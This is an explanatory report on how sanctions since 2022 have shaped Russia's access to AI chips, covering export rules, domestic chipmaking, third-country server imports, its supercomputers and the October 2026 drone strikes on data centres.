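# Russia's AI computing power and chip supply under sanctions since 2022

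## Baikal and Elbrus: Russian processors that were made in Taiwan

Since February 2022, the United States, the European Union and allied governments have restricted the sale of advanced chips to Russia. As a result, Russian companies could no longer directly buy the chips that most of the world uses to train AI models, and Russian chip designers lost access to the Taiwanese factory that made their Baikal and Elbrus processors. Baikal and Elbrus are not AI chips, so even if Russia had kept them, it would still have had very little hardware for training large models.

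### Processors, foundries and nodes

A general processor, or CPU, runs a computer's operating system and programs, working quickly through varied instructions a few at a time. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but they are also very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in training a neural network. The American company Nvidia is the main maker of GPUs. "AI accelerator" means any chip built to speed up AI calculations, including GPUs. The Russian technology news site CNews, in *Россия ищет замену Nvidia*, put the share of AI computing that runs on GPUs and tensor processors (another kind of accelerator) at 90% in 2026, with CPUs in a supporting role.

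Training a large model takes too much arithmetic for a single chip to be practical. A standard estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text therefore requires about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU released in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. At that rate, training would take 95 years on one H100 or five weeks on a thousand.

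Those thousand chips also have to work together. During training, the model and the running statistics for each parameter take up around 1.6 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore have to split the model over at least twenty chips, usually many more, which exchange results at every step over very fast links. The A100, Nvidia's previous generation, does roughly a third as much arithmetic per second as the H100, so a cluster of A100s needs about three times as many chips, and more links between them, to finish in the same time.

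Most companies that design chips own no factory. They send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. Foundries label each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, in nanometres. A smaller number generally means denser and more efficient circuits, though it no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Engineers lay out a chip for one node at one foundry, following that foundry's rules for transistors and wiring, so a designer who loses a foundry can't simply send the same files to another.

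### The controls of February 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, brought *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) into effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. The rule imposed new licence requirements for goods on the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of sensitive items. It also added two foreign direct product rules, one for Russia as a whole and one for Russian military end users. The bureau put 49 of those end users on its list of restricted companies the same day.

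The second of its instruments, the direct product rule, bound TSMC. US export law normally covers American goods, but this rule can extend it to a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan for a Russian customer. The rule applies if the maker knows the chip is going to Russia, and if either the chip or the essential equipment of the plant that made it is the direct product of listed US technology or software. The rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, then requires a licence to ship the chip from abroad. Because TSMC depends on American technology, a Russian-designed processor needed a US licence to travel from Taiwan to Russia, and the bureau reviews most such applications under a policy of denial.

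The EU, Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand had announced plans for substantially similar restrictions, according to WITA's *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions On Exports To Russia* (2022), a copy of the Commerce Department's announcement. In return, the United States exempted items produced in those countries from its new requirements. Taiwan was not among them, so the American rule applied directly to TSMC. The EU restricted sales of semiconductors and advanced computing equipment. The UK amended its Russia sanctions regulations through a series of statutory instruments on 1 March, according to Covington's *US, UK and EU Impose Additional Sanctions and Export Controls Against Russia* (2022).

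Taiwan imposed its own formal ban in June 2022, which in effect covered every modern processor. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, an analysis of Russian technology policy, gives two of the ban's thresholds: a clock speed above 25 megahertz and an arithmetic unit wider than 32 bits. Desktop processors passed 25 megahertz around 1990.

The first version of the US licence requirement left out three of the list's ten categories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations* added them, so the requirement then covered the whole list. US controls on AI chips for China apply only above certain performance thresholds. The rule for Russia has no threshold, so ordinary commercial processors also need a licence. The bureau later added goods by customs code to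 cover anything the list had missed. *What You Need to Know about the New Russia/Belarus Sanctions, Export Controls*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, mentions processors and processing units among the goods in a new supplement, which also applies to foreign-made goods under the direct product rule.

These licence requirements, the central American restriction on chips, were still in force more than four years later. As of 20 July 2026, *§ 746.8 Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, still included them for both countries.

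### What happened to the two processor families

MCST, a Moscow company, designed its Elbrus processors around its own architecture. Baikal Electronics based its Baikal processors on ARM, the British architecture that most of the world's phones use. Both companies designed chips for servers and client devices such as office computers, and had TSMC make them.

The most important customers were the state and the companies it regulates. In March 2022, according to The Russia Program, a presidential decree banned government agencies and operators of "critical information infrastructure" from buying foreign software. These operators include private firms in healthcare, finance, energy, transport, nuclear power and defence. Russian processors were supposed to reduce the same organisations' dependence on foreign hardware by giving them servers that no foreign vendor could withhold. The new Soyuz-5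 rocket also carries an eight-core Elbrus, according to Vedomosti's *«Союз-5» получил российский восьмиядерный процессор «Эльбрус»* (2026), and the same processor is planned for two rockets due to launch in 2027.

TSMC stopped shipments right after the invasion, months before Taiwan's formal ban. More than 300,000 processors, some finished and some half made, stayed in Taiwan. Baikal Electronics froze production of the Baikal-S, its server processor, which Russian data centres would have needed. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that the designs and documentation were Russian but that no factory in Russia could make the chips.

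The Russian government looked into moving production of both families from Taiwan to two Chinese foundries, SMIC and Hua Hong. According to the Russia Program, the Chinese manufacturers refused the work because they feared US secondary sanctions (penalties on foreign firms that deal with a sanctioned party). Even if a foundry had agreed, each chip would have needed what amounts to a new physical design.

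In June 2026 CNews reported in *В России реанимировано производство «железа» на «Эльбрусах»* (2026) that MCST had resumed production of Elbrus chips after a four-year gap, at a plant in an unnamed "friendly country", the Russian term for a state that has not joined the sanctions. The chips are the Elbrus-2S3 and the 16-core Elbrus-16S, two of the designs that TSMC used to make. CNews also reported that since spring 2026 MCST has again been offering them to electronics manufacturers, who adapt the chips to their own devices.

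CNews relied on four unnamed sources, two at electronics manufacturers and two among senior managers of microelectronics companies. Secrecy would be expected if the foundry is exposed to US penalties, but it also means that the report doesn't establish the country or the volume. The report seems to conflict with The Russia Program's statement that Chinese foundries refuse Russian orders, though they could both be true if the plant is in another country, or if a smaller Chinese firm made a different decision from the two large ones. The four-year gap is plausible, since a redesign for a new foundry might take about that long.

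A little evidence supports this. In July 2026 the Russian company Sitronics Group announced prototype servers built on the Elbrus-16S (CNews, *Sitronics Group разработала опытные образцы высокопроизводительного сервера на базе российского процессора «Эльбрус-16С»*, 2026). A company doesn't usually design a new server around a processor it expects never to receive again, but prototypes need only a few chips, and those could be old stock. Shipments in the tens of thousands would be much stronger evidence.

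Baikal Electronics has been working on smaller products. In September 2026 it announced more microcontrollers, the small, simple chips that run appliances and industrial devices, according to CNews' *«Байкал Электроникс» расширяет линейку отечественных микроконтроллеров* (2026). Two months later CNews named it as one of three firms behind a storage system for Moscow State University's new supercomputer, in *«Группа Астра», «Байкал Электроникс» и «Спинтроника» при поддержке Минобрнауки создали полностью российскую* (2026). The system, which the headline calls fully Russian, stores the supercomputer's data but does not perform its calculations.

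This had little effect on AI training, because Baikal and Elbrus are general-purpose processors. In an AI cluster, such processors support the GPUs by loading data, scheduling jobs and passing them instructions. If TSMC had kept delivering every chip that the two firms ordered, Russia would have had more servers of its own design in ministries and banks, but the same shortage of GPUs. The episode did hurt the prospects for a Russian AI accelerator, which would need a modern foundry, because after 2022 Russian designers had lost the one they used.

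### What Russia can make at home

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, much of its chip industry ended up outside Russia, in Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic states. The Russia Program cites an estimate that put Russian semiconductors 10 to 15 years behind the West. Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, in the Moscow district of Zelenograd, mass-produces chips at 90 nm and above, using processes licensed from the European company STMicroelectronics. These chips are adequate for bank cards, transport passes and many military and industrial parts.

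Since 2022 the government has been paying for Russian chipmaking machines, especially lithography machines. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a photomask, to print a circuit on a silicon wafer. The finest pattern it can print limits the node. Western and Japanese companies dominate the lithography market, and sanctions now keep those companies out of Russia.

The most mature Russian lithography machine prints at 350 nm, and a customer should receive the first series-built unit in December 2026 (Dexter, *Россия запускает литографы в серию*, iXBT, 2026). The next model, for 130 nm, exists as a prototype. Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, said in September that Russia and Belarus had built it together (Dexter, *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов*, 2026). The same day, Anton Alikhanov, the industry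 minister, said that engineers had already tested the laser that supplies the machine's light. Acceptance tests of the machine would start in the autumn, and the ministry planned to finish them by the end of the year (RIA Novosti, *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров*, 2026). A specification for a 90 nm machine was already written, and the ministry was choosing a contractor.

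Photomasks are a separate bottleneck, since a factory that can't make them has to send its designs abroad to have them made. CNews' *В России создали суверенную установку электронно-лучевой литографии для выпуска чипов* (2026) describes a Russian machine that draws masks at 150 nm with an electron beam. Manturov also said that a photomask centre in Zelenograd was nearing completion and would move down to 28 nm in stages, and that Russian firms had learned to produce about 60 critical materials in three years.

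The 28 nm figure applies only to the plates. To make 28 nm chips, Russia would also need a lithography machine that can print from 28 nm masks, and etching, deposition and inspection equipment of the same class. The best lithography machine it has built is the 130 nm prototype. A machine that has passed an acceptance test is still far from ready for a production line, where it must process enough wafers an hour and enough of the chips must work.

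These nodes are very old compared with those used for current AI accelerators. The leading foundries were producing at 130 nm around 2001. TSMC makes the H100 on a 4 nm-class process, and newer accelerators use even more advanced ones. Node names are only labels, so transistor density is a better measure of the gap. A 130 nm Pentium 4 from 2002 had 55 million transistors on about 146 square millimetres. The H100 has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, or about 250 times the density. At the Pentium 4's density, the transistors of a single H100 would cover nearly seven 200 mm wafers and use an impractical amount of electricity.

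So for some years a foreign foundry would have to make any competitive Russian accelerator, and it would be subject to the same American rule that stopped Baikal. MCST's reported arrangement suggests that a designer can sometimes find a plant willing to take the risk. But to be worth making, an accelerator needs a much more recent node than an Elbrus does, and very few foundries outside Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have one.

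### The October 2026 proposal

Operators of Russian state information systems and significant critical infrastructure have to use "trusted" Russian combinations of hardware and software. By 12 October 2026, the working group on infrastructure and data centres for AI, part of a government subcommission, had drafted rules that would exempt foreign GPUs from this requirement. CNews, drawing on the Russian edition of Forbes, gave the lack of domestic GPUs as the reason in the headline of *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026).

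The exception is narrow. Jin (2026), in *В России хотят разрешить чипы Nvidia для госструктур и критической инфраструктуры*, reports that the industry ministry must first confirm that the official registers of Russian equipment contain nothing with the required characteristics. The buyer must then declare the foreign hardware and agree its information-security measures with the FSB, the domestic security service. Monakhova, in *Российским разработчикам могут разрешить использовать иностранные чипы для ИИ*, notes that the permission would also be temporary. In principle, a Russian accelerator with adequate performance would end the exception once it was added to the registers.

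Jin also explains that the group thought it worthwhile because training and running models with hundreds of billions of parameters, including AI agents, can take thousands of accelerators, whereas a specialised application may need only tens or hundreds. The working group also noted that foreign hardware and Russian software do not always work together. The digital ministry responded cautiously, saying that all the agencies concerned would have to agree and that cybersecurity requirements would still apply.

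The proposal would relax a Russian rule without changing the American one. Dobrynin (2025) reported in *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*, for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, that Nvidia cut off supplies to Russia almost immediately after the invasion. A ministry that obtained every signature on the list would still have to find a seller for the chips in a third country.

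## Nvidia servers bought through third countries

Between April and August 2024, the Mumbai pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences exported to Russia 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers, Dell's most advanced model at the time. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) traced the shipments for Bloomberg in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, and they are still the best-documented Russian purchase of AI hardware since the invasion. The trade data include specifications for 998 of the servers, which list Nvidia H100 GPUs.

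The servers were worth $300 million, or about $270,000 each. Dell builds this model with eight GPUs, so the 998 servers would have contained 7,984 H100s. A training run that takes five weeks on 1,000 H100s would take four to five days on 8,000, if they were all in one cluster.

No public evidence shows that the H100 servers are in Russia's supercomputers. The buyers were two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S LLC, which may have resold the servers to many customers. *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, November 2026) reports that Russia's supercomputers use older Nvidia chips. Perhaps the H100s are in smaller private clusters, whose owners would have good reason not to publicize them.

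Lin and colleagues used records from the trade-tracking firms ImportGenius and NBD. Shipping documents for at least 834 of the servers listed Malaysia as the country of origin. Indian import data for March to August 2024 show 1,407 servers of the same model arriving from Malaysia, more than enough to supply the Russian order. Dell told the reporters it had stopped selling in Russia in February 2022, and Nvidia said it works with partners to make sure sales comply with export controls. Both statements could be true if someone further down the supply chain resold the servers.

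Shreya broke no Indian law, since India has not joined the sanctions. The US rule requires a licence for an H100 wherever the shipment starts, but American officials have much less power over a company in Mumbai than over one in Texas. Shreya had been exporting restricted technology to Russia since September 2022. The company started in Moscow in 1995 as a distributor of medicines. Between January 2022 and August 2024 it sold Russia about $22 million worth of medicines, while five months of server exports brought in over 13 times as much.

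The servers left India at close to the normal price, which the technology site TechSpot puts at an average of $260,000 for an XE9680. The final Russian customers may have paid more, but in mid-2024 the route through India doesn't seem to have added much to the cost.

### What the trade figures count

In December 2026 the Finnish public broadcaster Yle published a study of customs records since the invasion. According to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026), Yle found that more than 300 companies had together sold at least $108 million of Nvidia products to Russian buyers. US or EU sanctions already covered most of the goods when they shipped. Most of the sellers appear only once in the records, and nearly 80 have appeared on US or EU sanctions lists.

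That is roughly $360,000 per seller, not much more than the price of one of Shreya's servers. It also suggests a weakness in sanctioning sellers one by one. If a company makes a single delivery and then leaves the trade, sanctioning it afterwards prevents very little, though it may discourage others.

The sellers were in countries including China, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia, and a few were in the EU. *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji* (Petryszyn, 2026) describes two Finnish firms. One, Luminor, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Prosecutors have charged Luminor's chief executive with breaking sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*, and he denies it. The other, Finnlife, appears in the paperwork for a delivery to Mayak from Turkey.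 Its owner says the goods were not under restrictions.

Shreya's servers alone were worth nearly three times Yle's total, which covers almost five years, so Yle's "at least" figure must be a minimum. The gap is probably due to how customs records describe goods. A declaration for an XE9680 can give Dell's name and the model number without mentioning Nvidia, even though the GPUs account for most of the price. A search for Nvidia products would then miss a server that a search for the model would find. Customs databases also differ in which shipments they contain.

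Mislabelled goods push such counts down further. TechSpot reports that Russian customs figures showed imports of Intel processors falling by 95% in 2024. In the same year, the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought more than 120,000 processors, roughly 30% more than the year before. An industry executive said the discrepancy was partly because customs descriptions often omitted the word "processor". A company that wants to avoid attention can describe a chip as some other electronic part, so an analyst who searches by product name or customs code will see a fall in trade that was actually much smaller or didn't happen.

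In an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, The Wall Street Journal used United Nations trade data to calculate that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. Over the same period, the share coming from China and Hong Kong rose from 22% to 92%. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so these figures depend mostly on what its trading partners report.

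The Journal's total almost certainly leaves out Shreya's servers. In 2024, all countries other than China together supplied 8% of the imports. If that 8% included $300 million of Indian servers, the total would be at least $3.75 billion, and the pre-war total, before an 84% fall, would be about $23 billion. That would be around 8% of everything Russia imported in 2021, far too much for AI chips. So the Journal probably counted chips and parts, while the servers fell under another customs code. If so, imports of AI hardware fell by less than 84%, at least in 2024.

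The analysts TAdviser estimate that the Russian market for GPU-based AI accelerators was worth 62.7 billion rubles (about $750 million) in 2025, up roughly 20% on 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. That is about seven times Yle's total, even though it covers only one year. Nvidia cards made up 84% of the units, but the most popular model was the RTX 4060, a gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80. It can run small models but is poorly suited to training large ones. The number of Nvidia cards sold is therefore not a good measure of how many data-centre GPUs Russia obtained.

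The figures show that sanctions did not stop the trade, contrary to Reuters's description. They are also consistent with a serious shortage. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now in London, told the Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale." Shreya's 8,000 GPUs were a large purchase by Russian standards, but global demand for such chips has grown enormously since 2022, so even a steady supply would have left Russian companies further behind.

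### The modules in weapons

Some of the Nvidia hardware that reaches Russia ends up in weapons, but this is the Jetson Orin, a palm-sized computer with a small built-in GPU, rather than a server. Engineers use it in robots, cameras and drones to recognise objects on the device itself. TechSpot reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency lists a Jetson Orin from an S-71M cruise missile, and that investigators dated the part to March 2025. Ukrainian investigators also found one in an MS001 drone, a variant of the Iranian-designed Shahed, after it was shot down in June 2025. Nvidia said it sells the modules to students, developers and start-ups, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls.

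A Jetson runs models already trained on bigger machines. It costs between a few hundred dollars and about $2,000, so a buyer could get at least 500 of them for the price of one AI server in Russia today. They would still be useless for training a large language model, because they lack the memory and fast links that a cluster needs.

Export controls can hinder the training of large AI models even if they don't stop small shipments. A weapons maker that needs one module per drone can manage with hundreds of small deliveries, each from a different seller, but a company training a large model needs thousands of matching GPUs, preferably at about the same time. Allen Maggard, an analyst at the American non-profit C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that Russia's defence industry can for now afford Western chips for individual weapons, but that its civilian technology companies can't afford to use them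 to expand.

### Prices and waiting times in 2026

The route seems to have become much harder in 2026. On 8 October Oleg Lyubimov, executive director of the Russian cloud company Selectel, said that a server with Nvidia accelerators for modern AI models now costs a Russian customer at least $1 million. A similar system costs $450,000 to $500,000 in the United States. According to SecurityLab's *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов* (2026), Lyubimov said that Nvidia began monitoring GPU exports more closely in mid-2026. Deliveries to Russia were still possible, but getting around the controls cost more.

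Seven weeks later, CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cited an estimate by the Russian firm Kodik that deliveries of GPU servers had fallen from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026 under Russia's parallel import scheme, which makes it legal to import listed brands without the trademark owner's consent. Waiting times had risen from two months to six.

If Kodik is right, supply has fallen sharply. Even 99 servers with eight GPUs each would hold only 792 GPUs, about a tenth of what Shreya sent in five months.

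Both firms have a commercial interest in their claims. Selectel rents out computing power, and Lyubimov told the same audience that renting was a better deal than buying servers. Kodik's estimate appeared in CNews' feed of company announcements, where talk of a shortage can help a company sell its alternatives. CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026) has a similar warning from another supplier, which blames rising demand for AI but also sells hardware.

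Other evidence supports parts of the story. The claim of "thousands" is believable for 2024, since Shreya alone exported more than a thousand servers. Sergei Belov of Reg.Oblako, a competing cloud provider, told reporters that graphics accelerators had roughly doubled in price over the year and that deliveries took longer, though he warned against applying one figure to the whole market.

Gamers Nexus, an American hardware channel, gives a more independent account. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the channel's investigation, a network of shell companies sent H100s and H200s (the H100's successor) to Russia through China. That supply broke down in November 2026, when the Chinese intermediaries ran out of stock and tried to place an urgent order with an American IT company, which refused because it feared criminal prosecution.

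However, Lyubimov estimated that Russian cloud prices had risen only 10–15% in a year, and one might expect rents to jump if GPUs had almost stopped arriving. The head of a Russian data-centre association attributed the small increase to competition and to older equipment that providers had bought at lower prices. Customers also can't pay much more. These explanations are reasonable, and they imply that rents will rise as the old equipment wears out or becomes too slow.

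The direction of the change seems well supported, but its size much less so. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure of "tens", which covers only parallel import. Gray import, the purchase of restricted goods through intermediaries whether or not Russian law allows it, could be larger.

Nvidia has since announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, will also have to confirm where their accelerators are, using its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Computerra's *NVIDIA ужесточит контроль за местонахождением своих ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). These checks could reveal that a server had been moved from its declared data centre to Russia, but they wouldn't by themselves stop a Russian customer from renting a server that stays in place, for example in Kazakhstan, where a bank is ordering a large Nvidia cluster. A separate American licence rule now covers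 such rentals, as SecurityLab reported in *Серверы за границей, разрешение из Вашингтона* (2026).

### Memory prices and Russia's own import order

Sanctions explain only part of the higher prices. Memory has also become scarce worldwide, and Lyubimov said that memory modules had risen to five to seven times their earlier price. Memory used to make up 20–25% of a server's cost, so if nothing else changed, this rise would make a server 1.8 to 2.5 times as expensive. Memory alone could therefore account for the increase in the average server's price, which Lyubimov said had more than doubled since October 2025.

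Scarce memory can't explain the gap between American and Russian prices for an AI server, because American buyers pay for it too. The gap of at least $500,000 is a better measure of the extra cost of buying in Russia. It includes intermediaries' margins, longer transport, the risk of losing a shipment and perhaps Russian taxes. Comparing $1 million with the $270,000 that Shreya's servers cost in 2024 would be misleading, since the newer systems probably contain better GPUs as well as more expensive memory.

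Memory also began to get more expensive before the tighter checks. The Russian server market grew by 30% in 2025, to 180 billion rubles, but the number of servers stayed at 140,000 to 150,000, according to figures that the electronics maker Fplus gave CNews. Fplus attributed the growth mainly to higher prices for memory and solid-state drives. Yadro, another large manufacturer, agreed with the market value but not with the number of servers.

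In May 2026 Russia's own industry ministry made importing servers harder by removing about twenty brands of complete computer systems and storage devices from parallel import. ServerNews' *Власти России собираются упростить импорт IT-оборудования для ЦОД* (2026) lists the brands, which include HPE, Inspur, ASUS, IBM, Intel and Samsung. Companies can still import these products with the trademark owner's consent. Without it, customs can seize the shipment and the owner can claim compensation. Samsung suspended deliveries to Russia in 2022, so its consent is unlikely.

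This caused a shortage of memory and other hardware, which affected data centres first, according to CNews. By October, the government working group that had proposed letting state systems use foreign GPUs was also preparing to relax the order. A lawyer quoted by ServerNews said Russian companies assemble servers and storage systems but have no comparable domestic source of solid-state drives or memory chips.

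The order could have reduced the choice of AI servers and raised the price of storage, and it may explain some of the fall in Kodik's count. It doesn't explain why Nvidia's own chips became harder to buy, because Dell and Nvidia are not among the removed brands and the two customs codes don't cover a GPU card imported separately. The American controls, Nvidia's enforcement of them and strong demand worldwide caused that problem.

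Buyers who go outside official channels also face a greater risk of fakes. www1.ru's *Russian IT Market Hit by Wave of "Fake Hardware"* (2026) describes components with altered firmware, the built-in software that identifies and controls a part. Some fail only under heavy load, and buyers can hardly recognise the fakes without laboratory tests. AI training keeps hardware under such load for weeks, and Dell no longer provides support in Russia.

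### Chinese accelerators

Russia could buy Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's. In May 2026 German Gref, chief executive of the state-owned bank Sberbank, told Russian television that he hoped to run GigaChat, the bank's language model, on Chinese processors. Tom's Hardware considers Huawei's Ascend 950 family the most likely choice. Gref also visited China that month to discuss access to its most advanced chips. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive, according to AsiaOne.

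Huawei has plenty of other customers. According to Tom's Hardware, it aims to produce 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR in 2026 and expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has committed $5.6 billion to that chip, nearly half of the expected revenue, and Alibaba and Tencent have placed large orders.

Still, Sberbank would need far fewer chips than ByteDance ordered. A cluster of ten thousand chips would be big for Russia but use only 1.3% of Huawei's target for the year. Huawei could probably supply that many if it, or the Chinese government, made Russia a priority, so competing demand at best partly explains the lack of a deal. Price may have been another obstacle, or the fear of US penalties that led Chinese foundries to turn down Baikal and Elbrus.

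Even with a deal, Sberbank's engineers would have to adapt and test their code before they could use the chips. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, and Ascend chips use Huawei's own. This work is easier for running a finished model, the use Gref mentioned, than for training a new one across thousands of chips.

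## Supercomputers and data centres: what Russia has to compute with

Russia's best-known AI computers date from before the invasion. Yandex, the country's largest technology company and the owner of its main search engine, built three of them, with 3,776 Nvidia A100s in total. That is less than half the number of GPUs in Shreya's Indian servers, and the A100 is a generation older than those GPUs.

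| Machine | In service | Site until October 2026 | A100 GPUs | Speed (petaflops) | Top500 rank, June 2026 | Top500 rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | 2021 | Sasovo | 1,592 | 21.5 | 101 | 107 |
| Galushkin | 2021 | Vladimir | 1,088 | 16.0 | 134 | 140 |
| Lyapunov | 2020 | Sasovo | 1,096 | 12.8 | 161 | 172 |

The GPU counts, speeds and November ranks come from OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026), and the dates and sites come from ServerNews. A petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

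A training run that takes five weeks on 1,000 H100s would take a little over nine weeks on Chervonenkis. Yandex's three supercomputers could finish it in about four weeks if they worked together, but a source close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that they form three independent nodes, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021, but other countries have since built faster machines. It is now just outside the top hundred, which requires 22.74 petaflops. The three Yandex machines lost only six to eleven places each between June and November 2026, because just 27 new systems joined the list, the fewest in its history.

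### What the Top500 measures

The Top500 ranks computers twice a year by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a large system of linear equations. HPL uses 64-bit numbers, which many scientific simulations need. Neural networks usually work well with 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which modern GPUs process many times faster. A machine's rank is therefore only a loose guide to how fast it can train a language model. The current leader, China's LineShine, is 102 times as fast as Chervonenkis on HPL. But OpenNET lists only general-purpose processors for LineShine, so its advantage in AI training is probably much smaller.

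The list also includes only computers whose owners run the test and submit the result. Many companies don't, and a Russian company that bought its GPUs through intermediaries has good reason not to. China has 18 systems on the November list and Germany has 47, although China's AI industry is larger.

Russia has five machines on the list. It had twelve in 2012, two in 2020 and seven from 2021 to 2024. Besides Yandex's three, the current entries are Sberbank's Christofari Neo, in 181st place, and its older Christofari, in 273rd. Christofari Neo runs at 11.95 petaflops and uses the same 80-gigabyte A100s as Chervonenkis. Judging by its core count on the list, which includes the processing blocks inside the GPUs, it has about 790 A100s. Christofari has about 1,200 V100s, the generation before the A100. Grom, a smaller A100 machine that the mobile operator MTS entered in 2021, has since dropped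 off the list, as has Moscow State University's Lomonosov-2.

The SecurityLab blog post *Суперкомпьютеры России* (2026) collects figures for machines outside the ranking. It lists MSU-270, Moscow State University's newer computer, at "up to 400 AI petaflops". That is nominally almost twenty times the speed of Chervonenkis, but the figure is hard to interpret because the university has not published the number format. By Nvidia's specifications, about 1,280 A100s would reach 400 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, and about 100 H100s would reach it with 8-bit numbers and the most favourable way of counting, but the A100s would be roughly four times as useful for training.

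The online retailer Ozon has two clusters, Zayats and Volk ("Hare" and "Wolf"). Its current technical profile lists 20 petaflops for each, but earlier publications listed 20 petaflops for the whole complex. The Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, has added H200s to its cHARISMa machine and plans to start a second system at the end of 2026.

In 2026 an unnamed bank, one of Russia's ten largest, acquired a cluster of 22 H100 servers. At eight GPUs per server, the cluster would have 176 H100s, which is consistent with its published speeds. The blog post about the cluster doesn't name the seller.

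### A rough total

Top50, the national ranking of Russian supercomputers, could have filled some of these gaps, but its public archive ends in March 2023, so a total has to be compiled from separate sources.

The five ranked machines are equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, counting an A100 as a third of an H100 and a V100 as an eighth. Shreya's 7,984 H100s have nearly five times that capacity. If they are all running in Russia, most of the country's computing power for AI is outside its famous supercomputers. Adding the bank's cluster and MSU-270 brings the total to roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents. The total could be considerably higher, since other sellers also supplied GPUs, or lower, since some of the Indian servers may have gone elsewhere or broken down.

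The American company xAI opened its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, and American companies have since built much larger ones. Even the generous estimate for all of Russia is about a tenth of what Colossus had when it opened, and the ranked machines alone come to less than 2%. The research group Epoch AI estimated that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

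Most Russian companies don't need a machine of that size. CNews interviewed large buyers and manufacturers of AI hardware between July and September 2026 and found that most customers wanted balanced systems for running models rather than the biggest GPU clusters. Buyers may be asking only for what they can get. Still, the shortage of large clusters mainly affects the few organisations that train large models from scratch, above all Yandex and Sberbank.

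### The October 2026 drone strikes

On the night of 7–8 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, which housed Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. The next night they hit the company's largest data centre, in Kaluga. Another SecurityLab blog post describes it as a 63-megawatt site with 3,800 racks. On the night of 10–11 October they hit a data centre near Vladimir, which housed Galushkin. Yandex said that the Sasovo site had stopped completely and that part of the Kaluga site was out of action (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). The Vladimir site also went fully offline. Kyiv called the strikes retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

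Yandex had six large data centres, and its engineers regularly practised shutting one down and moving its work to the others. They had not planned for losing two and part of a third to Ukrainian drone strikes within four days. Taxis, payments, deliveries and email failed across Russia, along with the websites of banks, shops and news outlets that rented servers from Yandex Cloud. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud switched to emergency mode and advised customers to find backup capacity with competitors, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*.

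On the night of 13–14 October, drones then struck the data centre that Sberbank is building in Balakovo, in the Saratov region. The bank confirmed the attack and said that all its systems were working normally. The regional governor said that one woman had died in the strikes on the city. President Vladimir Putin then called an emergency Kremlin meeting on information security, Vedomosti reported.

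The Balakovo project matters mainly for Russia's future capacity. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026) puts its cost at 122.2 billion rubles ($1.4 billion) and its completion in 2030. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026) gives an earlier date, the first quarter of 2027, and a planned 120,000 servers. The dates may refer to different phases of construction.

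A few nights later, drones hit a data centre owned by the internet company VK during a large attack on St Petersburg and the surrounding region. VK said its services were running as usual, but users reported widespread failures, according to Радио Свобода's *Удар по облакам* (2026). ФедералПресс's *Восстановление после атак* (2026) describes further attacks on data centres into November.

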